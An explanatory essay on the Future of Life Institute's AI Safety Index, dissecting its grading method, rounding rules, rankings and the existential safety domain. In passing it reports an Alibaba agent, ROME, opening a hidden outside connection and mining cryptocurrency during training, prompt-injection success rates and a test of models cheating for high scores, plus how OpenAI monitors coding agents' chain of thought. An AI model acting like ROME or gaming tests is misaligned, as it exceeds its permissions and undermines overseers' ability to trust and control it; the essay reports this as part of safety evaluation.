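# First place with failing grades: what rankings in frontier AI safety indices tell readers

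## The AI Safety Index and its four scorecards

The AI Safety Index is a recurring scorecard of the safety practices of frontier AI companies, whose general-purpose models are among the most capable available. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks from AI, has published four editions: December 2024, Summer 2025, Winter 2025 and Summer 2026. For each edition, six to eight outside experts review evidence gathered by FLI and grade every company from A+ to F in six areas of safety practice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has come first every time, but its overall grade has never been higher than a C+. No company has scored above a D+ in the area that deals with losing control of very advanced AI.

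### Who publishes the index, and why

FLI was founded in 2014 and has more than 35 staff in the US and Europe, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), its press release for the Winter 2025 edition. Its president, Max Tegmark, is a professor at MIT. FLI also takes positions on AI policy and campaigns for them. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human abilities, until scientists broadly agree that people can control it and the public supports building it. In February 2026 it began a multimillion-dollar campaign for federal and state AI safety rules in the US.

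This background matters because FLI chooses the companies, decides what evidence counts, collects that evidence and picks the panel that assigns the grades. Two of the 37 items of evidence in the latest edition concern a company's dealings with FLI. One is whether the company filled in FLI's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the October 2025 statement. These are odd items for an index of safety practices, but they can hardly explain the low marks, because reviewers may give any item whatever weight they like and both items are in the area where the three leading companies get their best grades.

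The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explains the index in terms of incentives. The first edition, *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), aimed to encourage responsible development by promoting transparency, praising good efforts and pointing out areas of concern. In the two-page summary for Summer 2025, *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), FLI argues that competition can push companies into a race to the bottom in which they put profit before safety, and hopes that regular outside review will improve the incentives. According to the summary of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the index makes safety practices visible and comparable, "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". FLI also wants policymakers and the public to be able to tell genuine safety measures from empty commitments.

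Reputational pressure works largely through comparison, since executives dislike seeing a rival ranked above them. Distinguishing genuine safety measures from empty ones requires a fixed standard, because a comparison would still produce a winner if every company's commitments were equally empty. FLI tries to serve both purposes with one scorecard, which is much of the reason it is hard to interpret.

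### The six domains

FLI calls each of the six areas a domain. A domain is a group of indicators, and an indicator is one item of evidence, such as whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy. In the full Summer 2026 report, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the domains cover the following ground:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) concerns the tests that a company has actually run on its current flagship models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks, and the access it gives to outside testers.
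- Current harms (9 indicators) covers results on safety benchmarks, protections such as watermarks and user privacy, and, since Summer 2026, serious incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4 indicators) deals with a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards.
- Existential safety (4 indicators) is about preparedness for extreme risks from future AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, including loss of human control, and takes in both the company's strategy and its research.
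- Governance and accountability (4 indicators) asks whether a company's legal structure puts safety ahead of profit in an enforceable way, and whether employees can report dangers without reprisal.
- Information sharing (10 indicators) covers what a company discloses about its models' instructions and intended behaviour, its incident reports, the voluntary codes it has signed and its stance on safety laws.

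The domains have changed little since 2024, when the last one was called "Transparency & Communication". The indicators, of which the first edition had 42, have changed more. Scores from different editions are therefore roughly comparable, but small changes between them deserve little weight.

Existential safety most sets the index apart. FLI notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address it, and gives it its own domain because it regards planning for such risks as urgent. The overall score is the plain average of six domains, so existential safety counts for one sixth. Readers who find loss-of-control scenarios far-fetched can consider only the other five domains. Even in those, the highest grade any company received in Summer 2026 was Anthropic's B+ for information sharing.

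### Results of the four editions

The number of companies has grown by one with each edition, from six to nine. Five are American or American-owned: Anthropic, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Elon Musk's xAI (Grok). Three are Chinese: Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which appeared as Zhipu AI in the first two editions. Mistral, a French company, joined in Summer 2026.

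The table lists the companies in the order of the latest ranking. Each cell gives the overall letter grade, the score on a scale from 0 to 4.3, and the existential safety grade in brackets. A dash means FLI did not include the company in that edition. The Summer 2025 figures come from the web edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the Winter 2025 figures from its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), and the first and last columns from the full reports.

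| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C 2.13 (D+) | C+ 2.64 (D) | C+ 2.67 (D) | C+ 2.66 (D+) |
| OpenAI | D+ 1.32 (D-) | C 2.10 (F) | C+ 2.31 (D) | C 2.28 (D+) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ 1.55 (D) | C- 1.76 (D-) | C 2.08 (D) | C 2.01 (D) |
| Meta | F 0.65 (F) | D 1.06 (F) | D 1.10 (F) | D+ 1.32 (F) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D 1.11 (F) | F 0.62 (F) | D 1.12 (F) | D- 0.88 (F) |
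| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- 0.98 (F) | D- 0.87 (F) |
| xAI | D- 0.75 (F) | D 1.23 (F) | D 1.17 (F) | F 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | F 0.37 (F) | D 1.02 (F) | F 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F 0.33 (F) |

As of mid-November 2026, Summer 2026 was the latest edition listed by the Future of Life Institute. Its evidence stops at 3 June 2026, so the last column of the table doesn't reflect anything companies did after that date. The text of the Summer 2026 report differs from its scorecard in two places. It gives OpenAI a C+, and it puts the highest grade for existential safety at C-, although the highest in the scorecard is a D+. The table uses the scorecard's grades.

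Anthropic led the second-place company by 0.58 points in December 2024 and 0.38 in Summer 2026, so first place has never depended on rounding. The top three were also well ahead of the rest in Summer 2026, when Google DeepMind, in third place, scored 0.69 points more than Meta, in fourth.

The existential safety grades are lower and vary much less. Of the 30 that the panels gave over four editions, 19 were Fs and 11 were some form of D. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have ever scored above an F. OpenAI came second overall in Summer 2025 despite an F for existential safety, because its better grades elsewhere raised its average.

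### What the letters mean

American schools and universities grade from A to F, with no E. An A is worth 4.0 points, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus or minus moves the grade by about a third of a point, and FLI uses the version of the scale in which an A+ is worth 4.3. A C+ is worth 2.3 and a B- 2.7, so Anthropic's 2.66 is just short of a B-.

By convention, an A is excellent, a B good and a C satisfactory. A C is usually a pass, a D is a bare pass or a fail depending on the school, and an F is always a fail. Many US colleges require an average of at least 2.0 to graduate. In the Summer 2026 index, three of the nine companies met that threshold, Google DeepMind by 0.01 points.

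School grading is only a rough guide to the index's letter grades, because FLI gives its reviewers a description of each grade. For risk assessment in the first edition, a C meant a serious effort with notable limitations. A D meant that the company's assessments were "insufficient to gauge risk levels", and an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged in risk assessment at all. It is hard to see a D as a pass, since a risk assessment is supposed to gauge risk.

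"Failing" describes the existential safety grades much better than the leaders' overall grades. Most of the existential safety grades are Fs, and the rest are Ds, which many schools would also count as fails. The Future of Life Institute uses the word only for an F. In Summer 2026, it described the overall grades of xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral as failing. Anthropic's C+ is a pass by ordinary school standards.

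FLI says that even the strongest performers in the Summer 2026 results remain "far from meeting adequate safety expectations". In explaining its method, FLI does not specify a letter grade or score that would count as adequate, so there is no pass mark to compare with the 2.66. Readers have to judge the size of the shortfall from the reviewers' comments.

### Rank and absolute grade

FLI asks reviewers for absolute grades, which measure each company against a fixed standard regardless of how the others do. In 2024 it told reviewers to use an absolute scale "rather than just scoring companies relative to each other", and in Summer 2026 it again gave them grading scales based on that principle. The ranking comes from sorting the companies by score afterwards, so a company's rank, unlike its grade, depends on which other companies are in the list.

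It is unclear how strictly reviewers can keep to a fixed standard when they see six or nine companies side by side. The Future of Life Institute did not make this easier in the first edition, when it coloured some cells of the evidence tables to mark the best and worst companies. Still, the panels have plainly not graded on a curve, which would have given Anthropic an A all four times for coming first.

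A company's rank alone can also mislead readers about how its score has changed. Google DeepMind fell from second in December 2024 to third in Summer 2026, although its score rose from 1.55 to 2.01. Z.ai was fifth in both Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, although its score fell from 1.12 to 0.88.

A company's rank also depends on which other companies FLI includes. FLI selects companies mainly by the capability of their models, but it also wants at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia, which is presumably why it included Mistral. It kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had none of the ten most capable models at the time of selection. First place in Summer 2026 therefore means first among these nine companies, and one of them would rank first even if all nine failed.

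The Summer 2026 report ranks Anthropic first, ahead in five of the six domains, but FLI also judges the whole field, Anthropic included, to be far from adequate. Both can be true because the ranking only compares companies with each other. That comparison is useful to a business choosing between Claude and Gemini, but a legislator deciding whether to let AI companies police themselves needs to know how they measure up to a standard, and would be badly mistaken to treat first place as proof that a company is safe. People often repeat the ranking without the overall judgment, since "first" is shorter. What does someone who hears only that Anthropic came first learn about how safely the company builds AI?

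## How reviewers' grades become a score, a letter and a rank

Anthropic's first-place score of 2.66 in Summer 2026 is the average of its scores in six domains. Seven experts read evidence that FLI had compiled and gave every company a letter grade in each domain they covered. FLI converted the letters to numbers and averaged them to get each domain score. The experts didn't grade any company as a whole, so the ranking is based on these averages. Going through the steps shows where a different choice would have changed the result.

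### Choosing what to grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) first chooses which practices to assess. In 2024 it selected indicators for relevance and comparability. An indicator was relevant if academics and policymakers widely recognised the practice as part of responsible AI development. For comparability, FLI picked indicators that "highlight meaningful differences in safety practices" and left out precautions where the evidence didn't distinguish the companies. In Summer 2025, the first of its five criteria was "high signal value", meaning that an indicator reveals real differences between companies. The latest edition also concentrates on practices where FLI could identify differences.

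Reviewers can grade on an absolute scale even when the indicators were selected to show differences between companies. The scale sets how high or low the grades are, while the choice of indicators affects how far apart the companies end up. Exam setters face the same trade-off when they select questions. They can drop a question that every student gets right without changing the order of the class, but the exam then becomes a worse measure of how much the class knows.

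In the index, such omissions could bias the grades in either direction. The grades are too low if FLI drops something because all the companies do it well, and too high if it drops something they all do badly or all keep secret. One important omission is how well companies protect their model weights, the trained parameters that a thief could copy to get the whole model. FLI says it cannot assess this because companies disclose so little about it.

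FLI hasn't applied the criterion rigidly. Human uplift trials, which measure how much an AI model helps people do something dangerous, are still an indicator in Summer 2026, although FLI reports that no company ran one for the flagship models it assessed. An indicator that every company fails doesn't help to rank them, but it should still count towards an absolute grade.

### Gathering the evidence

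Most of the evidence is public. It comes from research papers, company policies, benchmark results, news reports and the system cards that companies publish alongside new models. FLI also sends each company a survey about things they seldom publish, such as how they use new models internally before release. The first survey had 85 questions and the latest had 35. Five of the nine companies answered in 2026.

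In the first edition, FLI took one grade step off the transparency grade of any company that chose not to take part in the survey. One step is about a third of a point, and transparency makes up a sixth of the total, so the penalty lowered a company's overall score by only about 0.05 points. The smallest gap between neighbouring companies that year was 0.10, so the penalty can't have changed the order. It also doesn't explain why xAI and Zhipu AI, the two companies that answered the questions, had the best transparency grades, since they were more than half a point ahead of everyone else. In later editions, taking part in the survey is an ordinary indicator.

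FLI arranges the evidence in grading sheets, which fill about 85 pages of the Summer 2026 report. Each domain has its own set, which lists the evidence for every indicator company by company. On biological and chemical risks, Anthropic's entries describe an exercise in which nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probed Claude Opus 4.7 for help with known weapons. OpenAI's entries list nine kinds of test, several of which compare GPT-5.5 with people who have PhDs. For DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, the entry is "Not Mentioned".

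The sheets also summarise Chinese regulation and the relevant European and American rules, which reviewers may use as a reference point. This gives reviewers a lot to read. In Winter 2025, the Future of Life Institute gave them ten days to grade eight companies on 35 indicators, although not every reviewer covered every domain.

### The rubric and the reviewers' discretion

For the first edition, FLI wrote what it called a rough grading rubric for each domain. In risk assessment, an F meant no serious engagement, while an A required companies to have a "detailed understanding of all risks associated with their systems", including how likely each risk was, with external verification.

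On this scale, even a B required state-of-the-art testing in all risk domains and some form of external assurance, so a reviewer who took the wording literally could hardly give more than a C to a company that checked its own work. The best risk assessment grade in that edition was a C+. The leading companies' grades are so low partly because the rubric describes what good risk assessment would look like, so a company can do better than its competitors without earning a B.

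In 2024, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) told reviewers to hold industry leaders and larger companies to a higher standard, reasoning that more capable models probably pose more risk. It also told them that it would later add a third of a grade for the smaller companies, xAI and Zhipu AI. FLI dropped this bonus for simplicity after reviewers had graded with it in mind, and says that the change didn't affect the ranking. FLI describes its Summer 2026 grading scales as setting the same expectations regardless of a company's size or location.

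Each reviewer gives each company one letter for a whole domain and decides how much each indicator should count. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on what they think most important, and a company can't raise its grade by doing well on a long list of minor items. But readers can't work out a domain grade from the evidence. In the governance domain, for example, reviewers thought Meta's whistleblowing policy was of reasonable quality, but also found that Meta was actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say against the company. A reviewer who cares most about written policy will give Meta a better grade than one who cares most about conduct, and both will have followed the instructions. FLI acknowledges a tension between this discretion and consistency.

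FLI does fix each domain's weight at one sixth, which has some odd effects. Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing. If a reviewer weighted the indicators in each domain equally, whistleblowing would make up one eighth of a company's overall score. The indicator for dangerous capability evaluations, which concerns whether a company tests its models for risks such as helping someone make bioweapons, would make up one thirty-sixth. Presumably no reviewer weights them so mechanically, but only the reviewers know what weights they used.

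### From letters to numbers and back

Suppose four reviewers give a company a B, a C+, a C and a C- in some domain. Those letters are worth 3.0, 2.3, 2.0 and 1.7, so the domain score is 2.25. FLI repeats this for each domain and takes the plain average of the six domain scores. The 2024 report includes numerical scores for every domain, so readers can check the averages. Anthropic's six scores that year were 2.67, 2.83, 1.67, 1.57, 2.42 and 1.63, which average 2.13, the published overall score. The averages also match the published scores for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and come within 0.02 for Meta and Zhipu AI.

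Turning a score back into a letter requires a rule for scores that fall between two grade-point values. FLI appears to always round down, so the 2.25 in the example becomes a C, although it is closer to a C+. FLI calls the grade-point values "grade boundaries", which suggests that a company has to reach 2.3 to get a C+. The rule is an inference from the published figures, but a fairly safe one, because it fits all 30 overall grades in the four editions and all 36 domain grades in the first edition. If FLI had rounded to the nearest letter, 15 of the 30 overall grades would have been higher.

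One of those 15 is Anthropic's latest grade. Its score of 2.66 is 0.04 short of a B- and 0.36 above the bottom of the C+ range, so rounding to the nearest letter would have made it a B-. A grade one step higher in any single domain would have done the same. No company scored above a C+, partly because the index rounds scores down.

Rounding down also explains why OpenAI's grade fell from C+ in Winter 2025 to C in Summer 2026. Its score dropped by only 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28, but that took it below the boundary at 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, and its grade stayed at C. Both changes are too small to mean much, but a reader who saw only the letters would conclude that OpenAI had got worse and Google DeepMind had not changed.

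The text of the Summer 2026 report gives OpenAI a C+, which is probably a slip. A different rounding rule is unlikely to explain it, because any rule that rounded OpenAI's 2.28 up to a C+ should also have rounded Anthropic's 2.66 up to a B-, and the same sentence gives Anthropic a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported OpenAI's grade from the scorecard, a C. The text also mentions a C- for existential safety, which looks like another slip and makes the best result seem a step better than it was.

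Readers who try to calculate a company's overall score from the letters in the scorecard will get too low a figure, because converting a domain score to a letter discards any amount above the grade boundary. Anthropic's six letters in Summer 2026, for example, average 2.55. The letters give too low a figure for all nine companies, which is further evidence that FLI rounds domain scores down too.

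### How much one bad domain matters

In a plain average, a good grade in one domain makes up for a bad grade in another. The table shows this for the top three companies in Summer 2026. The middle columns give each company's average with an F (0) or an A (4.0) in existential safety and the other five domains unchanged. The figures are approximate because the domain scores had to be estimated from the letter grades. The last column shows the overall grade each company would get if only its lowest domain counted.

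| Company | Published score | With an F on existential safety | With an A on existential safety | Lowest domain grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | about 2.4 | about 3.1 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | about 2.0 | about 2.7 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | about 1.8 | about 2.5 | D |

If Anthropic had received an F on existential safety for having no plan at all to control very advanced AI, it would still have earned a C+ overall and come first. With an A for excellent preparation, its overall grade would have been a B, two thirds of a letter higher.

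Whether this is a fault depends on what the overall grade is for. Under an average, companies get credit for improvement in any domain, which suits FLI's aim of encouraging better practice. But an average is a poor guide to a company's safety if a failure in one domain can be catastrophic however well the company does in the others. For example, a good whistleblowing policy might alert the public to a dangerous AI system, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to control it.

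Anthropic would have come first in all four editions if each company's overall grade were its lowest domain grade instead of an average, but it would have shared first place in the last two. In Summer 2026, it would have tied with OpenAI at D+. In Winter 2025, by the domain grades that the Future of Life Institute published, it would have tied with OpenAI and Google DeepMind at D. In December 2024, its lowest grade was a D+ and the next best company's was a D-. In Summer 2025, its D on existential safety compared with a D- for Google DeepMind and an F for OpenAI.

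Grading each company by its lowest domain would also have problems. Six of the nine companies would have received an F in Summer 2026, and the index would no longer have shown that Meta does considerably more than Mistral. Companies would also have had little reason to improve anything except their worst domain. A compromise would be to keep the average but require a minimum grade in every domain, as many professional exams do. If an overall C had required at least a C in every domain, no company would have received a C in any edition.

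### How firm the order is

Anthropic's lead depends little on how much each domain counts. In each of the last two editions, its letter was at least as good as every other company's in all six domains, so no reweighting of those letters could put another company ahead. Scores may differ within a letter, since FLI says that OpenAI led in risk assessment in Summer 2026 although both companies got a C+. Even so, if OpenAI's existential safety score had been at the top of the D+ range and Anthropic's at the bottom, that domain would have had to count for more than half of the total for OpenAI to overtake Anthropic.

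A single harsh or generous reviewer could hardly have changed the winner either. Anthropic beat OpenAI by 0.38 points in Summer 2026. With seven reviewers grading every domain, one of them would have had to mark Anthropic down by an average of about 2.7 points relative to OpenAI to erase that lead, the difference between a B- and an F. With only three reviewers per domain, the markdown would have had to be a little more than one full letter in every domain.

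The order lower in the table is much less reliable. In Summer 2026, Z.ai in fifth place finished 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba Cloud in sixth, which is effectively a tie. If one of the seven reviewers had changed one F to a D- in one domain, a company's score would have risen by almost 0.02, because that step is worth 0.7 points, about twice as much as any other. In Winter 2025, five companies were within 0.19 points of each other, from xAI in fourth to Alibaba Cloud in eighth. As Axios reported, xAI then fell to seventh and Meta rose from sixth to fourth. xAI's score did fall substantially, from 1.17 to 0.65, but a drop of 0.2 would have been enough to take it from fourth place to last in the Winter 2025 table.

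These calculations show only how much the result could move if a reviewer graded differently. How much the reviewers actually disagreed is unknown, because FLI keeps individual grades confidential and publishes averages without any measure of their spread. A C could come from seven reviewers who all chose a C, or from a panel split between As and Fs. The few domain scores of exactly zero are an exception, because an average can be zero only if every reviewer gave an F. xAI received a zero in risk assessment and Zhipu AI in existential safety in 2024.

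The confidentiality may be justified, since reviewers might hesitate to give a powerful company an F under their own name. But FLI could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming anybody, so that readers would know which gaps to take seriously. This matters because each domain has few graders. At least four reviewers graded each domain in 2024, and FLI required only three in Winter 2025.

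The four first places are also not four independent findings, because Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur sat on all four panels and made up more than half of the latest one. Averaging reduces the effect of one reviewer's unusual judgment, but not of a view that most of the panel shares, whether about existential risk or about what a responsible company looks like. But the overlap makes editions easier to compare, because changes in the scores are less likely to come from changes in the panel.

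### What companies don't disclose

The reviewers can only grade what they can see, which is a more serious limit. Companies control most of the evidence, and FLI has to assume that their official reports are truthful because it can't check them. It also admits that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A company that tests its models carefully but publishes nothing will look much the same as one that doesn't test them.

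The reviewers seem to have disagreed about how to treat missing information. When they graded governance in Summer 2026, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers there. All three companies got an F. An F is reasonable if the grade is meant to reflect what a company has shown the public, since outsiders have no grounds for trusting safeguards they have never seen. It is weaker evidence about what goes on inside the company.

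Disclosure also matters at the top of the ranking. Going by the letters in Summer 2026, about 60% of Anthropic's lead over OpenAI comes from governance, where Anthropic got a B and OpenAI a C, and information sharing, where Anthropic got a B+ and OpenAI a B-. The rest comes from current harms and safety frameworks. The two companies got the same letters in risk assessment and existential safety. So Anthropic leads mostly because of its structure and openness, rather than better tests for dangerous capabilities or a better plan for controlling future AI. Openness is valuable, and outsiders can't check anything without it, but a reader who hears "first in AI safety" could easily assume the lead comes from better testing or control.

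Relying on disclosure could also penalise honest companies, if reporting their own failures lowered their grades. The evidence is mixed. Alibaba researchers reported in a paper that, without any instruction, an AI agent called ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer during training and used company hardware to mine cryptocurrency. The grading sheets included the incident, but reviewers credited Alibaba with having "properly addressed it", and the company's C- for current harms was one of the better grades outside the top three. At least in this case, reviewers don't appear to have lowered the grade because the company disclosed a failure.

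### Does the method penalise open-weight models?

Mistral came last in Summer 2026, with an F in every domain except information sharing, where it got a D-. It has released many of its models with open weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. A company in this position could object that the index favours closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service.

This objection has some merit. One indicator in the current harms domain covers whether a company prevents users from removing a model's safeguards through fine-tuning (training it further). A company can refuse dangerous requests if it runs its own fine-tuning service, but it can't supervise what people do with weights it has published. For incident response, the grading sheets record whether a company can quickly withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded.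 In 2024 reviewers explicitly criticised Meta for publishing the weights of its most advanced models, and the Winter 2025 edition from the Future of Life Institute advised Meta to be more cautious about doing so.

But there is some evidence that open weights make a model less safe, in which case a lower grade for them is fair. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, in which open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. One test used prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 94.3% of the time against an open model from Nvidia and 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The pattern isn't uniform, since Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7 did badly on a different test, which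 measured whether models cheat to get a high score. The results are also only indirect evidence about Mistral, whose models may be better or worse than Nvidia's.

Open weights have safety benefits too, and the index has given some credit for them. The 2024 grading sheets counted Meta's downloadable weights as a form of access for outside researchers, and reviewers thought its open approach might reduce the risk of a few companies holding too much power. An index that put more emphasis on that risk could reasonably treat open weights as a strength.

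None of this can account for most of Mistral's low score. The penalty should be greatest in current harms, but even with an A there, Mistral's overall score would have been at most about 1.0, a D, and well below Meta's 1.32. Without that domain, Mistral would have scored below 0.4. Z.ai also releases open-weight models, and it got a C- in current harms. Mistral's other grades mostly reflect things that any company could do whether or not it releases its weights. Mistral has published no safety framework, but it could publish one, along with a whistleblowing policy, and keep all its models open. It also didn't answer FLI's survey, and FLI says that its leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI.

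## Why no company passes on existential safety

Reviewers have never given a company more than a D+ on existential safety, mainly because no company has published a credible plan for keeping control of very advanced AI. That reason has hardly changed since 2024. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind get better grades than the rest mostly because they do more research on the problem, but reviewers don't consider any of the three ready for it.

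### What reviewers look at

The four indicators are a company's published strategy, its monitoring and control of the AI it uses internally, its technical safety research, and its support for outside researchers. Strategy is the broadest. In the Summer 2026 grading sheets, the Future of Life Institute expects it to cover three subjects:

- Alignment and control. Alignment means giving an AI system goals that fit what people intend, and control means being able to stop it from doing harm if that fails. A company should have detailed research plans that are "highly likely to solve" both problems soon.
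- The arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that rivals people across most intellectual work. A company should say when it would halt development, and how it will build defences against cyberattacks by terrorists or states.
- The period after that. A company should explain how it would stop insiders from using such AI to seize political power, and how people would share the benefits if AI caused mass unemployment.

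FLI found no public strategy of this kind at any of the nine companies, and no public plan that quantified the risk of alignment or control failing. The three leaders had at least published documents on the subject. Google DeepMind's safety researchers wrote a long technical paper in April 2025 that is perhaps the closest thing to a plan. They propose two lines of defence against a misaligned model, one in the model itself and one in the security measures around it. Before releasing a model, the company would have to argue either that the model lacks the ability to do serious harm or that the safeguards would catch it if it tried.

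Anthropic's main document, a 2023 essay, describes what the company would do if alignment turned out to be easy, difficult or impossible. If it proved impossible, Anthropic would present the evidence and push for a halt to AI progress. OpenAI has published a list of principles, such as human control and several layers of defence.

The other companies had much less. Meta added loss of control to its safety framework in April 2026, with two threat scenarios. It also mentioned larger dangers, such as AI systems that copy themselves, but made no binding commitment to assess or reduce them. Z.ai told FLI that it had an internal strategy but hadn't published it. xAI had made early efforts but had shown no sign of progress since. FLI found nothing from DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

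Internal monitoring matters because a new model usually first works on long tasks with access to real systems inside the company that built it. OpenAI had the most concrete evidence of this monitoring. It uses one AI model to watch the AI agents that write code for its staff. The monitor reads everything the agents do, including their chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), and alerts the company to suspicious behaviour.

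Anthropic has promised to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for problems, in connection with a threshold for models that can automate research. It lists stricter controls, such as enforcing its usage rules on employees up to the chief executive, only as recommendations for the whole industry. It concedes that AI systems will do much of the research and analysis behind its risk assessments, and that very capable systems might be able to deceive their overseers. Google DeepMind says it will add safeguards if it judges the risk from internal use of certain models unacceptable, and Meta promises regular risk reports on internal use.

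Z.ai, which got an F, gave surprisingly detailed answers to the survey. It says it keeps logs of all internal use for at least 30 days, analyses them for abnormal activity, and automatically edits or regenerates suspicious outputs. FLI found no public plan to support these claims, and no plan at all from xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

The research indicator is easier to compare. FLI counted publications since 2023 that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misaligned or misused AI. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had 46, Google DeepMind 40, OpenAI 28, Meta 9 and Alibaba Cloud 4. The other four companies had none. The top three produced about 90% of the total. Anthropic's output has grown quickly. In 2025 it published 20 of these papers, more than OpenAI and Google DeepMind combined.

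Support for outside researchers follows a similar pattern. Google DeepMind runs a fund that gives out $5 million to $15 million a year, OpenAI has committed $7.5 million to a fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Anthropic pays for four-month fellowships mentored by its own researchers. FLI found no grant or mentorship programme at the other six. But DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral publish model weights, which gives researchers deeper access than the leaders usually offer. DeepSeek also releases versions saved partway through training.

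### The reviewers' reasons, from 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, the Future of Life Institute had only some of its seven reviewers grade existential safety, because the domain requires technical expertise. Those reviewers found that no company had an official strategy for keeping advanced AI under control. They thought Anthropic understood the technical problems in some depth, including the danger of an AI system deceiving its developers, but that its approach was unlikely to prevent the major risks. They found OpenAI's principles reasonable but didn't accept them as a plan. They considered Google DeepMind's research useful but immature, and objected that one team's blog posts didn't represent the whole company's strategy.

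The reviewers were blunter in Summer 2025. One called it "deeply disturbing" that companies were racing towards human-level AI when none had "anything like a coherent, actionable plan" for keeping it safe and controllable. OpenAI got an F that time, possibly in part because it had lost safety teams, which the Future of Life Institute (FLI) advised it to rebuild. FLI asked every company to publish a first concrete plan, "however imperfect".

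No company satisfied the reviewers on existential safety, and the three top-ranked companies each got a D. By Winter 2025, executives at many of the companies had spoken about existential risks, but according to a passage of the report quoted in Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025), this talk had not led to "quantitative safety plans" or credible internal monitoring.

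In Summer 2026, reviewers again found that even the top three companies had "no explicit safety strategy". According to the Future of Life Institute, they scored above the rest only because of their research and their support for outside researchers. One reviewer called Anthropic's plan for reducing existential risk "sensible but entirely inadequate". Several accused Anthropic and OpenAI of risking an irreversible loss of control by "racing towards recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better AI systems. Better safety research wouldn't answer that accusation, because the reviewers were objecting to what the companies are trying to build.

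Some reviewers also doubted that the companies' research is aimed at the right problems. Anthropic favours interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, but one reviewer objected that "detection is not prevention". Even a tool that finds most problems would miss some, and studying a model's internals leaves out the circumstances in which people use it. A reviewer argued that alignment isn't enough either, because some of the worst harms so far, such as chatbots encouraging delusions or suicide, come from models that are too eager to please. Relying on a model's chain of thought met similar scepticism, since what the model writes may not be its real reasoning.

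The complaint that detection isn't prevention is fair for OpenAI's monitor, which, as OpenAI describes it, raises an alert but doesn't block anything. It is less fair for the whole approach, because detection does prevent harm if staff can act on an alert in time. OpenAI also lists human approval of an agent's actions among the safeguards it might use for more dangerous models. That would be prevention, but the list is only illustrative. The companies have done more to detect misbehaviour than to make sure they can stop it.

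The order of companies in this domain is therefore a poor guide to how well prepared they are. It mainly separates three companies with large research programmes from six without. Research doesn't explain every difference, since OpenAI got a slightly better grade than Google DeepMind in Summer 2026 with 12 fewer papers, possibly because of its monitoring. Reviewers gave Anthropic credit for studying the problem, so its D+ above Meta's F doesn't show that it is partway to a working plan.

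### How high the standard is

FLI has changed its description of each grade considerably. The table paraphrases the scales that reviewers received for this domain in the first and latest editions.

| Grade | December 2024 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Strong quantitative guarantees against catastrophe from superintelligent AI | Comprehensive strategy based on evidence, with quantitative safeguards and research plans |
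| B | Strategy will very likely prevent catastrophe | Strong strategy, with technical methods likely to prevent catastrophe |
| C | Strategy will probably prevent catastrophe | Basic strategy and general preparedness, with few technical or measurable safeguards |
| D | Strategy might reduce some large risks | Weak strategy, with vague or incomplete plans |
| F | No strategy, or a useless one | No credible strategy; no safeguards, or a company that adds to the risk |

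A C is much easier to earn on the newer scale. In 2024 it required a strategy that would probably work against superintelligence, and it's doubtful that anyone had one. In 2026 it required only a basic strategy and a general research effort. The three leaders seem to meet that standard, yet the best grade was a D+ in both years.

Reviewers may have taken the word "strategy" literally and decided that a collection of essays and research papers doesn't amount to one. They may also expect more now that models are more capable. Any who graded this domain in 2024 may still have the old scale in mind. Under the new wording for an F, a reviewer can also fail a company for increasing the danger, however much safety research it does. Without the individual grades and comments, readers can't tell which of these explanations is right.

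Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, asked companies to prove that they can reduce the risk of losing control of AI to one in a hundred million per year, which he compared to the requirements for nuclear reactors. He said AI executives instead admit that the risk could be one in ten, one in five or even one in three. His statement was published with the Winter 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index.

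Those admissions presumably refer to total risk rather than annual risk, so they aren't directly comparable with Russell's annual limit. But a total risk of one in ten, spread evenly over 20 years, is still about 0.5% a year, or roughly 500,000 times that limit.

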